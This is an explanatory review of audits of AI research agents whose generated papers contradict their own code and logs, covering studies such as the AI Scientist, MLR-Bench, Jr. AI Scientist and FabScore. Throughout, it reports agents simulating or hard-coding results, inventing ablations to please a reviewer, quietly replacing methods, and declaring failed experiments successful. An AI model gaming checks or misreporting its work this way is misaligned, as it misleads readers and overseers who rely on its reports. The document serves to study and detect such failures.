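# When AI-written papers do not match their own code and logs

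## How an AI-written paper is made and where it can part from its evidence

An AI research agent is a system built on a large language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results, often as a complete scientific paper. Most of these systems work on machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. Besides the paper, each run leaves a folder of what auditors call artifacts: the code, the settings, the result files, and the execution logs, which record what the program did and printed as it ran. The paper should describe what is in the folder, but often it does not, and few readers can tell. Readers can question a human analyst about a report, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*, but an agent's report often goes to people who never see the code or the logs.

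In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented what it called the first end-to-end framework for automated research in machine learning, at a cost of less than $15 a paper. A year later, such papers were passing peer review. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three machine-written manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Papers from two other systems, Carl and Zochi, which rely more on human oversight, passed review at an ICLR workshop and at the main ACL conference on computational linguistics. In March 2026, the journal *Nature* published an article on the AI Scientist, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

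### One run, stage by stage

An agent of this kind works through a fixed sequence of stages, called its pipeline. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists four: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper, and reviewing it. The AI Scientist is a convenient example of these stages because its developers published its prompts.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how much of a result is luck. A baseline is the existing method that the new one has to beat. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see how much it contributed. An evaluator is the program that computes the score.

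A language model proposes research directions, checks them against a database of published papers, and stores the chosen one as structured text with a title, a hypothesis and a list of planned experiments. This text stays in use until the end of the run. For the manuscript that passed workshop review in 2025, the plan included tests on two standard language benchmarks, on machine translation and on semantic parsing. The experiments in the finished paper used synthetic arithmetic expressions instead. The manuscript disclosed this, and no harm resulted. But the writing model had the whole plan in its prompt alongside the results, so it had to distinguish the work the system had planned from the work it had done.

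The 2024 version started from a small program that humans supplied. A coding assistant edited the program and ran it. If a run failed or took too long, the assistant received the error message, repaired the code and tried again, up to four times. After each experiment, it wrote notes in the style of a laboratory journal.

The later version writes its own program from scratch and searches through a tree of variants. Each node holds one program with its plan, scores, running time, figures and any error it produced. The system labels a node "buggy" if its program crashes or if a vision model finds its plots misleading. The search has four phases: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. At the end of each phase, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next phase starts from that node. Further nodes repeat the selected experiment with different seeds so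 that the paper can give a mean and a spread.

Little is lost up to this point, because the system prompts its programs to save their measurements in numerical files, and a crash leaves an error trace. The difficulty is that there are so many results. One run can leave dozens of programs, most of them near-copies of one another, each with its own accuracy and loss. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who had to search such folders, describe thousands of machine-written result entries, many of which hold the same value for different quantities. A number therefore means very little without its provenance, a record of the run that produced it.

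Information is lost when the experiments are condensed for the writing model. In the 2025 system, that model receives three summaries, one each for the baseline, the main research and the ablations. These can include figure descriptions, plotting code and the locations of the numerical files, but the model only receives text and cannot open the files. If a summary omits that a run stopped early, or gives a score without the node it belongs to, nothing later in the prompt supplies the missing information.

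The published prompt for writing the manuscript gives the model the idea, the summaries, the script that draws the final figures, a list of figure files, and a vision model's descriptions of those figures. It does not list the experiment code or the raw logs, although it tells the model not to hallucinate "any results not in the logs". Without the logs, the model cannot check its sentences against them. It can at best stay close to the summaries, which makes the paper only as accurate as they are.

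The size of this gap depends on the system's design. In the 2024 system, the coding assistant that had run the experiments also wrote the paper, section by section, from its own notes and plots. The gap was wider in a 23-stage pipeline described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), where the writing model had data about the experiments but no access to the logic of the program it was supposed to explain. *ScientistOne* also points out that each stage in such pipelines takes the previous stage's output as given, so an early error turns up in every section of the finished paper, and this consistency makes the paper look coherent.

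The AI Scientist's last step is an automated review of its own paper. The reviewer receives the manuscript as a PDF and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a verdict. It can point out a thin bibliography or a missing comparison, but it cannot check whether a table matches a result file.

### Three kinds of mismatch

An invented example illustrates the possible failures. An agent proposes that a classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative will do better if its training gives extra weight to rare words. The agent plans to use three seeds. The classifier reaches 81.0% accuracy on the test data with the first seed and 84.0% with the second. The third run runs out of memory partway through training and produces no test result. The baseline, without the extra weight, scores 80.0%. The manuscript then reads: "Weighting rare words raises accuracy from 80.0% to 84.0%, averaged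 over three seeds."

The two completed runs average 82.5%, so the paper's 84.0% is a *paper-log mismatch*, a number that the logs or result files contradict or do not support.

Reporting "three seeds" when the third run did not finish is a case of *unperformed work*, meaning an experiment that the paper presents as complete although it crashed, was cut short or never ran. To catch this, an auditor has to notice that there is no record of a third finished run.

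A *paper-code mismatch* occurs when a paper describes a method that its code does not carry out. Suppose that in the example the coding model also deleted the lines that give rare words extra weight while fixing an unrelated error. The program would still run and print accuracies, but the "new method" and the baseline would be the same classifier, and the improvement would be due to chance. This failure is arguably worse than a wrong average, because 81.0% and 84.0% would be correct measurements, but not of the method the paper describes.

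Each of these must be checked against a different part of the folder. In the scheme of Meng and colleagues, a numerical claim must trace back to a recorded output, such as a log entry, and a claim about method must trace back to the code that implements it. The categories overlap; the invented sentence, for example, contains two of them. They are also common. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers on open scientific problems, submissions that failed on integrity usually did so because work was never done or numbers did not match the recorded evidence.

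Leaving out routine implementation details is normal in any paper and does not count as a mismatch. A faithful report of a bad experiment doesn't count either. If the test reviews had also been in the training data, the 82.5% figure would match the logs perfectly but give a reader almost no useful information. Tracing a number to its run shows where the number came from, but not whether the experiment was any good.

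### Four ways to the same wrong sentence

Go back to the manuscript's "84.0%, averaged over three seeds". At least four different histories could have produced it.

The model may have *invented* a value. Its prompt contained a plan for three seeds but results for only two, 81.0% and 84.0%, and it may have filled the gap with a plausible 87.0%, which makes the average exactly 84.0%. This would be hallucination in the strict sense, meaning text with no source in what the model received. An auditor who searches the folder for 87.0 will find nothing and can call the number untraced, but that alone does not prove the model invented it, since somebody may have deleted the file or never released it. A value can also be invented earlier. If the coding model responded to the crash by hard-coding the third result, that is, typing 87.0 into the program, the number would appear in both the log and the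 summary. The paper would then match its own log, and only someone reading the code would find the problem.

The *pipeline* may also have passed on the wrong file. For example, the tuning phase might have completed three seeds on a smaller set of reviews, with a mean of 84.0%, and the script that collects the results might have opened the tuning file instead of the final one. The writing model would then have copied its input correctly, so changing its prompt or using a better model would not help. The fix is probably one line in the script.

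In another case, the summary was correct and complete, but the model reported the second seed's 84.0% as the average. This is a misattributed number, a real value copied from the wrong run. It is hard to catch because the obvious check, searching the files for the reported value, finds a match.

Finally, the model may have *knowingly reported the best run*. In that case, it saw 81.0%, 84.0% and a crash, and reported 84.0% because that looked better. "Knowingly" should claim no more than the evidence supports. That evidence is usually a transcript, the running text an agent produces as it works, in which the agent notes both values and picks one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the InnovationEval benchmark, where transcripts show agents aware of such selection. They also cite research finding that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process behind its answer, so even a transcript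 is imperfect evidence.

This last history is harder to separate from a pipeline fault than the list suggests. A system can favor the best run because its designers built it to rank runs by score, without a model ever having to choose between an honest report and a better number. Luo and colleagues found that in two open-source systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, the mechanism that decides which experiments to report had access to test results and systematically preferred experiments that scored well.

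Some auditors call all of this fabrication. They use the word for any mismatch between a paper and its artifacts, without implying intent. But the word still suggests intent, and it suggests that the remedy is to look for made-up numbers, which is why Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to it. In the invented example, that search would find something in only one of the four histories.

A reader who has only the paper cannot tell these cases apart, or even see that anything is wrong, because the sentence is the same in each. The reported number is plausible, and a table listing 81.0, 84.0 and 87.0 would pass any arithmetic check. The abstract, results and conclusion all agree because one model wrote them from one summary. An experiment by Luo and colleagues offers some support for this pessimism. They had a language model look for faults in agents' research, and it classified 51% of cases correctly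 from the paper alone, about what guessing would give, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Their faults were errors of method, such as reporting only favorable runs, so the results apply to mismatches in general only by analogy.

The whole folder would expose the file from the tuning phase and show that 87.0 has no source. But the careless copy and the deliberate choice of the best run leave the same code, logs and result files. An auditor needs the transcript to tell them apart, and many audits do not have one.

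## The AI Scientist: wrong numbers found by outside and inside readers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) were the first outside team to publish a systematic test of the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI had released with open code in 2024. They ran the system themselves, so they had all the files it produced. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* reports the results for twelve research ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI and peer review, repeats both counts correctly, but its only source for them is this evaluation.

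The team tested the 2024 version of the system with GPT-4o, a language model from May 2024. Newer versions have replaced both, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

### Twelve ideas, seven manuscripts

The 2024 system starts from a template containing the human-supplied program, a plotting script, a research goal and a few seed ideas. Beel and colleagues chose recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, and asked for new ways to make them use less energy. The program in their template learned to predict film ratings from MovieLens-100k, a standard dataset of 100,000 ratings. It measured its accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. Baumgart, then a third-year bachelor's student, did the coding and ran the experiments. OpenAI charged $42, or $6 per manuscript, and the work took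 about 25 hours of human time after installation.

Beel and colleagues supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more. The code for both supplied ideas ran, but the code for five of the system's ten did not, because the coding assistant could not fix the errors. They found that its repair attempts often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

The system wrote papers only for the seven experiments that ran, not for the five that failed, so it never presented a completely failed experiment as a success. The wrong numbers therefore appeared in papers for which the writing model had real results. The complete failure of an experiment cannot explain them, although a single failed run within an otherwise working experiment might.

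### What was wrong with them

Beel and colleagues spend one sentence on the wrong numbers in the four manuscripts, mentioning discrepancies in performance metrics and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). This suggests a mixture of paper-log and paper-code mismatches. They do not list the errors or say which numbers they checked against the code and logs, how much rounding they allowed, or whether a second person repeated the check. They also don't separate "incorrect" numbers from "hallucinated" ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper alone whether the manuscripts contained invented tables or a few miscopied settings. The code is public, and the paper refers readers to it for more examples of faulty experiments.

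They describe two projects in more detail, and neither is a clear case of a number that contradicts its log.

One experiment tested an idea from the team's own earlier research. In k-fold cross-validation, an experimenter splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times, tests it each time on a different part, and averages the scores. The team's variant, e-fold cross-validation, adjusts the number of parts to save energy. It changes only how the experimenter measures a model, so it should not improve the model's predictions. The AI Scientist's results nevertheless showed e-fold beating k-fold. The system's plan was to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it kept e at 2 throughout and did not re-run the k-fold baseline. In a first version of their paper, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), the team suggested that statistical noise or an incorrectly run baseline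 explained the apparent gain.

The system's prompts, printed in the supplement to Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper, help explain both faults. The coding assistant is told that the baseline results are already available and that it need not run the baseline again, so it was allowed to skip that run. But according to Beel and colleagues, the template tested its model on one fixed split of the data. The baseline results it supplied therefore probably contained no k-fold score, and the assistant would have needed to produce one.

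The assistant can change e only by editing the program between runs, because the system starts every run with the same command and forbids the assistant to add arguments to it. For this project, Beel and colleagues counted 818 characters added in the first iteration and a net change of zero in each of the next four. These counts are consistent with the assistant never editing the program again, but they don't prove it, because replacing one digit with another also leaves the length unchanged.

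A fault like this can easily lead to a false statement in the paper. After the runs, the assistant types a label for each one into the plotting script and describes the plots in a notes file, which it later uses to write the manuscript. The published prompts include an instruction to use the correct names, but no step that compares the labels with the settings in the code. If the assistant had labeled several identical runs as e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, the paper would have presented one setting as four, even though every score would still have matched a result file. Beel and colleagues do not say what the manuscript claimed here, so it is unclear whether this happened.

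The other project they describe led to a claim of an energy-efficient algorithm. The evidence was a better RMSE and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, while memory use went up. The manuscript did not discuss whether one second was more than noise, or what the extra memory meant for energy use. All of these figures may be accurate, and checking them against the logs would not reveal the error, which is in the conclusion. The set-up may have encouraged such a claim, since the team asked for energy savings but gave the system a template that, by their description, measured prediction error.

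The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but found none of their serious problems. It reasonably criticized the experiments for using only one small dataset, which was the team's choice. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers the team gave it, including some that conference reviewers had accepted, so its rejections carried little information.

### How much weight four in seven can bear

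With only seven manuscripts, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the system's output with wrong numbers would run from about 18% to 90%, even if the seven were a random sample. They weren't, because all seven came from one template, one dataset, one language model and one research topic. A different template might have given a better or a worse result. Beel and colleagues name most of these limits themselves. The finding supports little more than the claim that wrong numbers were not a rare accident in this system.

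A student reproduction at Beel's university adds only limited evidence. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan used the same GPT-4o model, film ratings and energy-saving theme for a machine-learning course. Three of eight experiments failed, and the other five led to papers, at about €9 each. Five of Beel's twelve experiments had also failed, making eight failures in twenty overall, so the failure rate at least looks stable for this kind of task.

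The reproduction contains almost no information about wrong numbers. Papoyan read all five papers and describes a check of the numbers in each abstract against the tables, but gives no result for it. That check would also miss a wrong value that appears in both places. Papoyan archived the raw logs but does not report comparing the papers with them. The five papers therefore can't be counted as free of mismatches. The most visible faults were missing figures, with several papers showing captions and file names where the plots should have been.

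Neither study had a comparison group of human-written papers, and people make similar mistakes. According to the abstract of Beel and colleagues' paper, the coding assistant added 8% more characters per iteration on average, but their results section gives 8% for the first iteration only, with much smaller changes afterwards. Papoyan repeats the 8% as a general average and also reports Beel's 3.5 hours of human work per manuscript as 3.5 hours of running time. Auditors look for misattributed numbers like these in machine-written papers. These errors don't affect the main findings, but they show why a rate of four in seven can't be called unusually high without a human rate to compare it with.

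### What the developers admitted

The system's developers had warned of such errors before any outsider tested it. In their 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that the AI Scientist may implement an idea incorrectly, that this can be hard to catch, and that users should check the code by hand before trusting the results. They also reported that it occasionally made critical errors when writing up and evaluating results, and in rare cases could "hallucinate entire results". They advised readers to treat its papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take the scientific content at face value.

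The developers considered the problem of invented results solved, because they had told the system to include only results it had directly observed. Beel and colleagues tested the public code after the developers' paper had appeared and still found wrong numbers in four of seven manuscripts. Both statements can be true, because an instruction against invention might stop a model from making up a table but wouldn't stop it from copying a real value into the wrong row or describing a setting that the code never used. Beel and colleagues did not sort the errors they found by type, so their count cannot show how well the instruction worked. The developers list types of error but give no counts, only words like "rarely" and "occasionally".

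One of the developers' own templates, whose program Lu and colleagues print in full, shows that a writing model can have little information about how an experiment was run. For each dataset, the program's summary file stores four measurements: training time, inference time, the error on the evaluation data, and a score for how closely the generated data resemble the real data. It does not store the type of computer, the software versions or the number of repetitions, so any of these details in a manuscript must come from another source or be a guess. The file also labels its four values "means", even though the program trains only once per dataset. Because of this human-written label, a model could reasonably describe the values as averages over several runs, which would be false.

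In their March 2026 *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues still named incorrect implementations of the main idea and errors in the experiments as common failures. They also listed "many types of hallucinations", but their example was now inaccurate citations, and the main text no longer mentioned invented results. The main text gave no rates for any of these failures. Lu and colleagues warned that confident errors of this kind have been surprisingly hard to eliminate in AI systems and might continue to prevent people from reliably trusting the output.

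According to the article, the developers chose the three manuscripts for the 2025 workshop experiment, which used the second version of the system, by filtering its outputs by hand at every stage. A manuscript had to fit the workshop's topic and be correctly formatted, and its code had to run without errors and correctly implement the idea. So the team had already looked for paper-code mismatches, and presumably discarded manuscripts that had them, before the workshop's reviewers saw anything. The criteria did not include checking the reported numbers against the result files. The developers point out that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the three. The accepted paper is therefore poor evidence of how often the system's text and code agree.

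The second version of The AI Scientist passes information between stages, including summaries for the model that writes the paper. Its developers, Lu and colleagues, regard this as a safeguard. They argue that it links later stages to earlier ones and limits how far the plan, results and paper can diverge, but they do not report measuring how accurate the summaries are.

The AI Scientist's developers report that newer language models write better papers. Across models released from 2023 to 2025, the papers' scores rose with the model's release date, and the trend was statistically significant. But the scores came from the developers' own automated reviewer, which was given only the PDF, so more convincing writing could have raised them without any gain in accuracy. Other auditors have since compared the system's papers with its files, checking papers claim by claim and, in 2026, examining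 the system's second version.

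## What agents report when an experiment fails: MLR-Bench, Jr. AI Scientist and four attempted papers

The 2024 AI Scientist wrote no paper when an experiment failed completely. Other systems go on to write one even if the experiment failed. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *MLR-Bench* that when a coding agent could not run an experiment, it tended to simulate it to produce results for the paper.

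### Eight tasks out of ten

MLR-Bench is a collection of 201 research tasks from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. Each task consists of a workshop's overview and list of topics, so an agent has to find its own research question. The team also built a simple system, MLR-Agent, to attempt the tasks. A language model proposes an idea and expands it into a research proposal. Claude Code, a coding agent running on a model from February 2025, then writes and runs the experiments, and a language model writes a paper from the results.

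To keep the experiments manageable, Chen and colleagues tested this stage on only ten tasks, which they picked by hand as suitable. In eight of the ten, the reported results rested on synthesized or placeholder data instead of an experiment that had run, and this is the source of the 80% in their abstract. Even if the tasks had been chosen at random, eight in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Seven of the ten tasks concern trustworthy AI.

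The abstract calls such results "fabricated or invalidated". "Invalidated" apparently means that no real run produced the number, since the team reports no repeated experiments and elsewhere writes "unvalidated" and "unverified". Their grading form for experiments also has a yes-or-no question about hallucination, which is broader because it covers anything incorrect that departs from the research proposal. An agent that honestly ran a different experiment from the planned one might get a "yes". The team doesn't say whether the count of eight comes from this question.

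The count comes from an LLM judge, which grades research against written criteria using two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had access to the code and the execution logs. The team averages their scores, but the two often disagree. On a ten-point scale for soundness, one set of MLR-Agent's papers averaged 2.0 from Gemini and 5.6 from Claude, while the AI Scientist-v2's papers on the same tasks averaged 5.0 from Gemini and 2.4 from Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have graded its own work leniently, though the study does not test this. It is unclear how the team counted a task on which the two models disagreed.

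Ten people who had reviewed for conferences also scored the papers, two to a paper. Their scores did not differ from the judge's significantly more than they differed from each other. This agreement only weakly supports the judge's scores, because there were so few papers, and it does not verify the count of eight.

A separate analysis in the appendix is better evidence. The two models searched the papers for four kinds of error, and human annotators then checked the evidence for each one. For both MLR-Agent and the AI Scientist-v2, faked results (invented, or from experiments nobody had run) and mismatches between paper and code were each confirmed in more than half of the ten tasks. Almost all the AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults, although the team ran that system on a small model, o4-mini, with one attempt per task. Because the annotators started from what the models had flagged,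 they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find errors that both models had missed. "More than half" is therefore safer to cite than 80%. A later audit checked papers by MLR-Agent claim by claim.

### From a failed run to a table

In one case, a human reviewer became suspicious of a paper because it reported unrealistic values for R², a measure of how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for. The LLM judge also rejected the results after reading the code. Chen and colleagues then checked the execution logs and found that the coding agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead.

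The published prompts show how simulated values can reach a paper. The agent's scripts must save their results in a structured file and draw figures from them. The agent then writes a summary with a table that compares the new method with the baselines. The writing model receives this summary along with the idea, the literature review and the proposal. Once simulated values are in the results file, the later steps simply copy them. As with any hard-coded value, the paper then matches its files, and readers can find the problem only in the code or a log of the failed attempts.

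The team's prompt for the experiments includes the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." But the same prompt requires scripts that run without errors, figures that are not empty, and a table of results for all methods. It allows a smaller subset of the data if the full dataset is too large, but contains no instruction for an experiment that cannot run at all. In that case, an agent could obey the ban on fake data only by leaving most of the other requirements unmet.

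Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to put output that looks complete ahead of output that is correct. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A simple test would have been to repeat the runs with a prompt that accepted a report of failure, then compare the results.

The agent was also instructed to delete datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) larger than one megabyte once the experiment was finished. This saves disk space but makes auditing harder, because a trained model is good evidence that training took place.

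Human reviewers mostly relied on the text of the papers, and they caught results that looked wrong. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not the 0.65 the paper reported. This check works only when the agent's simulated results are implausible. The LLM judge, which read the code and logs, found more cases.

### Experiments that exist only in the manuscript

Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, makes it harder for a crashed experiment to end up in a paper. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built it on the AI Scientist-v2 and describe it in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. The system starts from one published paper and its code, and tries to improve on the method. Claude Code edits the program but has no permission to run it. Separate software runs each version and labels it buggy if it leaves no result file. Only working versions move on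 to the next stage.

Made-up results still got into the manuscript during the writing. After the first draft, an AI reviewer criticizes the manuscript and the writing agent revises it, for three rounds. When the reviewer complained that the ablation studies were insufficient, the agent often added ablation studies that did not exist, and the review score then went up. The system had never planned these experiments, so there was no failed run behind them.

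Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies for fabrication. They told the agent not to invent data when a reviewer asked for an experiment it didn't have, and they gave it the real results in a structured summary with a detailed description of each setting. The summary was particularly important because the agent, even when told not to invent data, still tended to do so if it lacked enough correct information to write about. The team gives no counts for either remedy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

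This did not fully solve the problem. The developers released three papers, one for each baseline, and two of them describe auxiliary experiments that never took place. These descriptions are in the analysis sections, which a reader is less likely to check than the main results. The third paper has a milder fault. It presents an optional processing step that is in the code but that the experiments never used. The developers blame the many rounds of edits, which had made the program hard to describe accurately.

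They found these errors by comparing each manuscript with the code and the result files. They were well placed to do so because members of the team had written two of the three baseline papers. They had chosen these three manuscripts as the best of eighteen, six per baseline, so the system's typical output is probably worse.

An AI reviewer that receives only the manuscript cannot tell whether anyone ran an ablation, just as the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer cannot check a table against a result file. A made-up ablation may even count in the paper's favor. Among the eighteen manuscripts, the paper that the developers chose for one baseline scored 6 out of 10 with DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. Other versions scored 6.25 and 6.5, but when the developers read them, they found more hallucinated numbers and claims than in the paper they had chosen. The differences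 are small and the papers few, but selecting by review score here would have favored a paper with more hallucinations.

### A simpler method under the old name

An agent can also respond to a failed experiment by replacing the method with one that runs. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). They gave four research ideas to a chain of language-model agents, with Claude Code doing the programming and the writing. Three of the four projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper that was accepted, after human and AI review, at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as first authors.

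The clearest example of drift comes from a planning project that aimed to combine a world model, a learned simulation of an environment, with a tree search, which looks ahead through branching sequences of actions. The two parts were to learn together, so that planning errors would also improve the simulation. The agent wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but its training program supplied situations in batches. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, and the cloud service's time limits kept cutting it off.

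Claude Code treated the slowness as an error in the method. It rewrote the training program around an actor-critic approach, a standard technique in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good they are. The rewrite removed the tree search, which was the point of the project. In its notes, the agent claimed that the rewrite preserved the core idea of learning both parts together.

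A separate evaluation agent caught the change. It called the method's name a "misnomer" because it still referred to tree search, and asked for transparent documentation of the switch. The experiment was uninformative because the test environment was so easy that the new method and its baseline both scored almost perfectly. The project ended without a paper, but a paper with the original title would not have matched its code.

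The evaluation did not always catch failures. Trehan and Chopra report that their agents repeatedly declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. In another project, the agent had to rebuild an existing system, Dreamer, as a baseline. Its code mistakenly gave Dreamer a constant zero instead of the environment's reward, so the part that learns from rewards learned nothing. The baseline performed 95% below its published result, which made any comparison with it meaningless. Agents nevertheless described outputs like these dummy rewards, or an error of exactly zero, as a successful test of the hypothesis. The formal evaluation of this project later gave the implementation a low rating for fidelity.

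Trehan and Chopra attribute the false successes to evaluating agents that relied on the coding agent's reports about its own work and did not look at the raw logs. The accepted paper had similar problems at first. A person had to point out degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and the first automated draft played down the limitations. After human editing, the paper passed a code audit by the conference.

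These are observations from four projects, without counts or controlled comparisons. People also stopped most of the failed experiments, so the study cannot show what the agents would have written about them.

### What sets off the substitution

The failures in these studies started in different ways, and an auditor would have to look for each in a different place.

When data or software is missing, agents usually substitute a placeholder. In the MLR-Bench logs, agents turned to synthetic results after runtime errors or after failing to load a package their code depended on. Programmers routinely use placeholders to test whether the rest of a program works, but a placeholder does harm when nobody replaces it. The zeros in the Dreamer project were accidental, according to Trehan and Chopra, but still spoiled every measurement that followed. An auditor can look for placeholders by checking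 the code for a constant or a random-number generator where real input should be.

Timeouts more often lead to a reduced experiment. Besides switching to simpler methods, Trehan and Chopra's coding agent sometimes ran programs in a "sample" or "test" mode. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes agents that shrink datasets and cut training budgets without saying so. A smaller experiment can be legitimate, and MLR-Bench's prompt permitted smaller datasets. The mismatch arises when the paper reports the full-sized experiment instead. The logs should show this if they record how much data the program used and how long it trained.

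Some programs are too hard for the agent to write. In Trehan and Chopra's project on cooperation between agents, the system had to put a complex method into a single file. On two runs it delivered only a sketch and admitted this in a note inside the file, once describing the program as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton" (MVP means minimum viable product). That disclosure is honest, but a writing model that never sees the code would not learn of it. In *Beyond Execution*, agents made a more deceptive substitution. They replaced a component that had failed to learn with a function that looks up the answer, which can make the program score very well.

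Unlike these, pressure to deliver a complete paper doesn't require anything to go wrong first. In Jr. AI Scientist, a reviewer's request was enough. The system also has to keep changing its method until it beats the baseline, and during development this produced a different type of false gain. In one task, telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the test program supplied the two kinds in separate batches. The agent's code adjusted the scores within each batch, so the adjustment depended on which kind the batch contained. The improved score was a real measurement and would have matched its log, but the method was invalid. Miyai and colleagues noticed because they knew how researchers in this field run the test.

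The pressure also influences what happens after a crash or a timeout. MLR-Agent had no instruction for ending a project without results. Trehan and Chopra's system could stop, usually because a person decided to stop it, and three of its four projects ended as acknowledged failures. This suggests that a permitted way to report failure matters a good deal, but the two systems also differed in their models, their tasks and the amount of human help. None of these studies gave agents the same failure under different instructions. The problem persists with more recent models. *Into the Unknown* found that agents in 2026 still reported work in their papers that they had not done.

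## Conference submissions written by AI, checked claim by claim

Most of the audits described so far covered a dozen papers or fewer, and they counted faulty papers or faulty experiments. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 144 AI-written papers number by number. Of the 6,978 results they extracted, 50.0% were confirmed, 21.2% contradicted the code or the stored files, and 28.8% could not be judged from the files. The team calls every mismatch a "fabrication", whatever its cause.

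Ninety of the papers came from three automated systems, thirty from each: the 2024 AI Scientist, MLR-Agent, and FARS, a 2026 system from Analemma whose agents work together without human help. The team does not say how it picked them. Hui Chen is the first author of both MLR-Bench and FabScore, so the team was auditing its own system when it checked MLR-Agent.

The other 54 papers were submissions to the 2025 Agents4Science conference. Its organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the selection process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 315 submissions and turned away 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the remaining 253, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and 48 were accepted. Only 27 of those had code available. FabScore covers all 27, plus a sample of 27 rejected papers.

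### How FabScore reaches a verdict

A coding agent checks the claims in four stages. For the main results, the team used Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agent first extracts the claims. Each figure counts as one claim, as does each number in a results table and each number in the results text that isn't already in a table. The agent skips captions, statements without numbers, and settings such as the number of seeds. In the invented example of the review classifier, 80.0% and 84.0% would be claims, but "three seeds" would not. A large table can yield dozens of claims that all depend on the same few lines of code, which affects how to interpret the percentages reported later.

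The next step is static analysis, in which the agent reads the paper, the code and any stored results without running anything. It settles every claim that the code or logs clearly support or contradict. For a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the plot, because somebody could have put the image file in the folder by hand.

If reading does not settle a claim but the folder contains a program that might, the agent runs the program. It checks one claim at a time with the smallest useful command and may not change the source files. If a results file is missing, it must first try to regenerate the file with the project's own code. The team had one graphics processor for this work and says long experiments are one reason some claims remained unresolved.

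Finally, each claim receives one of six verdicts:

- Verified: the code, the stored results or a new run supports the claim.
- Data fabrication: the program uses different data from the data in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the program carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper.
- Result fabrication: data and procedure match the paper, but the reported number does not match the output.
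- No code files: the folder contains nothing relevant to the claim.
- Insufficient evidence: the folder contains something relevant, but too little for a decision.

The team groups the last two as "unverifiable". In the terms used earlier, data and experiment fabrications are paper-code mismatches, and most result fabrications are paper-log mismatches.

A claim that fails in more than one place gets the label of the earliest failure, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, if a program runs on made-up data and the paper also miscopies the program's output, the claim counts only as a data fabrication.

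The agent is not allowed to call a claim a mismatch merely because its code is missing. This rule protects authors who uploaded an incomplete folder. But an experiment that was never run, like the invented ablations in the Jr. AI Scientist's drafts, can then be labeled "no code files" and left out of the count of mismatches. The unverifiable claims therefore probably include some of these experiments, and FabScore cannot measure how many.

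### What the mismatches were

The 1,479 mismatches consist of 99 data, 1,174 experiment and 206 result cases. The team also assigned a reason to each one.

| Type | Main reasons | Share of type |
|---|---|---|
| Data (99) | Synthetic data in place of the real data in the paper | 64.6% |
| | A dataset name that is wrong or does not exist | 21.2% |
| | Values in the paper that conflict with the data files | 14.1% |
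| Experiment (1,174) | Simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment | 44.6% |
| | A wrong formula or metric | 24.0% |
| | Program logic that departs from the paper's description | 18.8% |
| | A model or dataset that is not available | 3.8% |
| | A bug that stops or spoils the run | 3.5% |
| Result (206) | A conflict with stored logs or result files | 85.9% |
| | A conflict with a new run of the code | 10.2% |
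| | A mathematically impossible value | 2.9% |

The largest group, about 520 claims, consists of numbers that a program simulated or that were written directly into its code. This group and the synthetic datasets together make up about 40% of all mismatches. The MLR-Bench study had already found such numbers, and FabScore found them in far more papers.

"Fabrication" is the wrong word for some of the claims in the table. A wrong formula explains about 280 of them, and that is a common programming error that human researchers make too. The agent's instructions also assume intent. They tell it to treat a number copied from the wrong run as a "deliberate mis-mapping", but the files alone can't show that the copying was deliberate.

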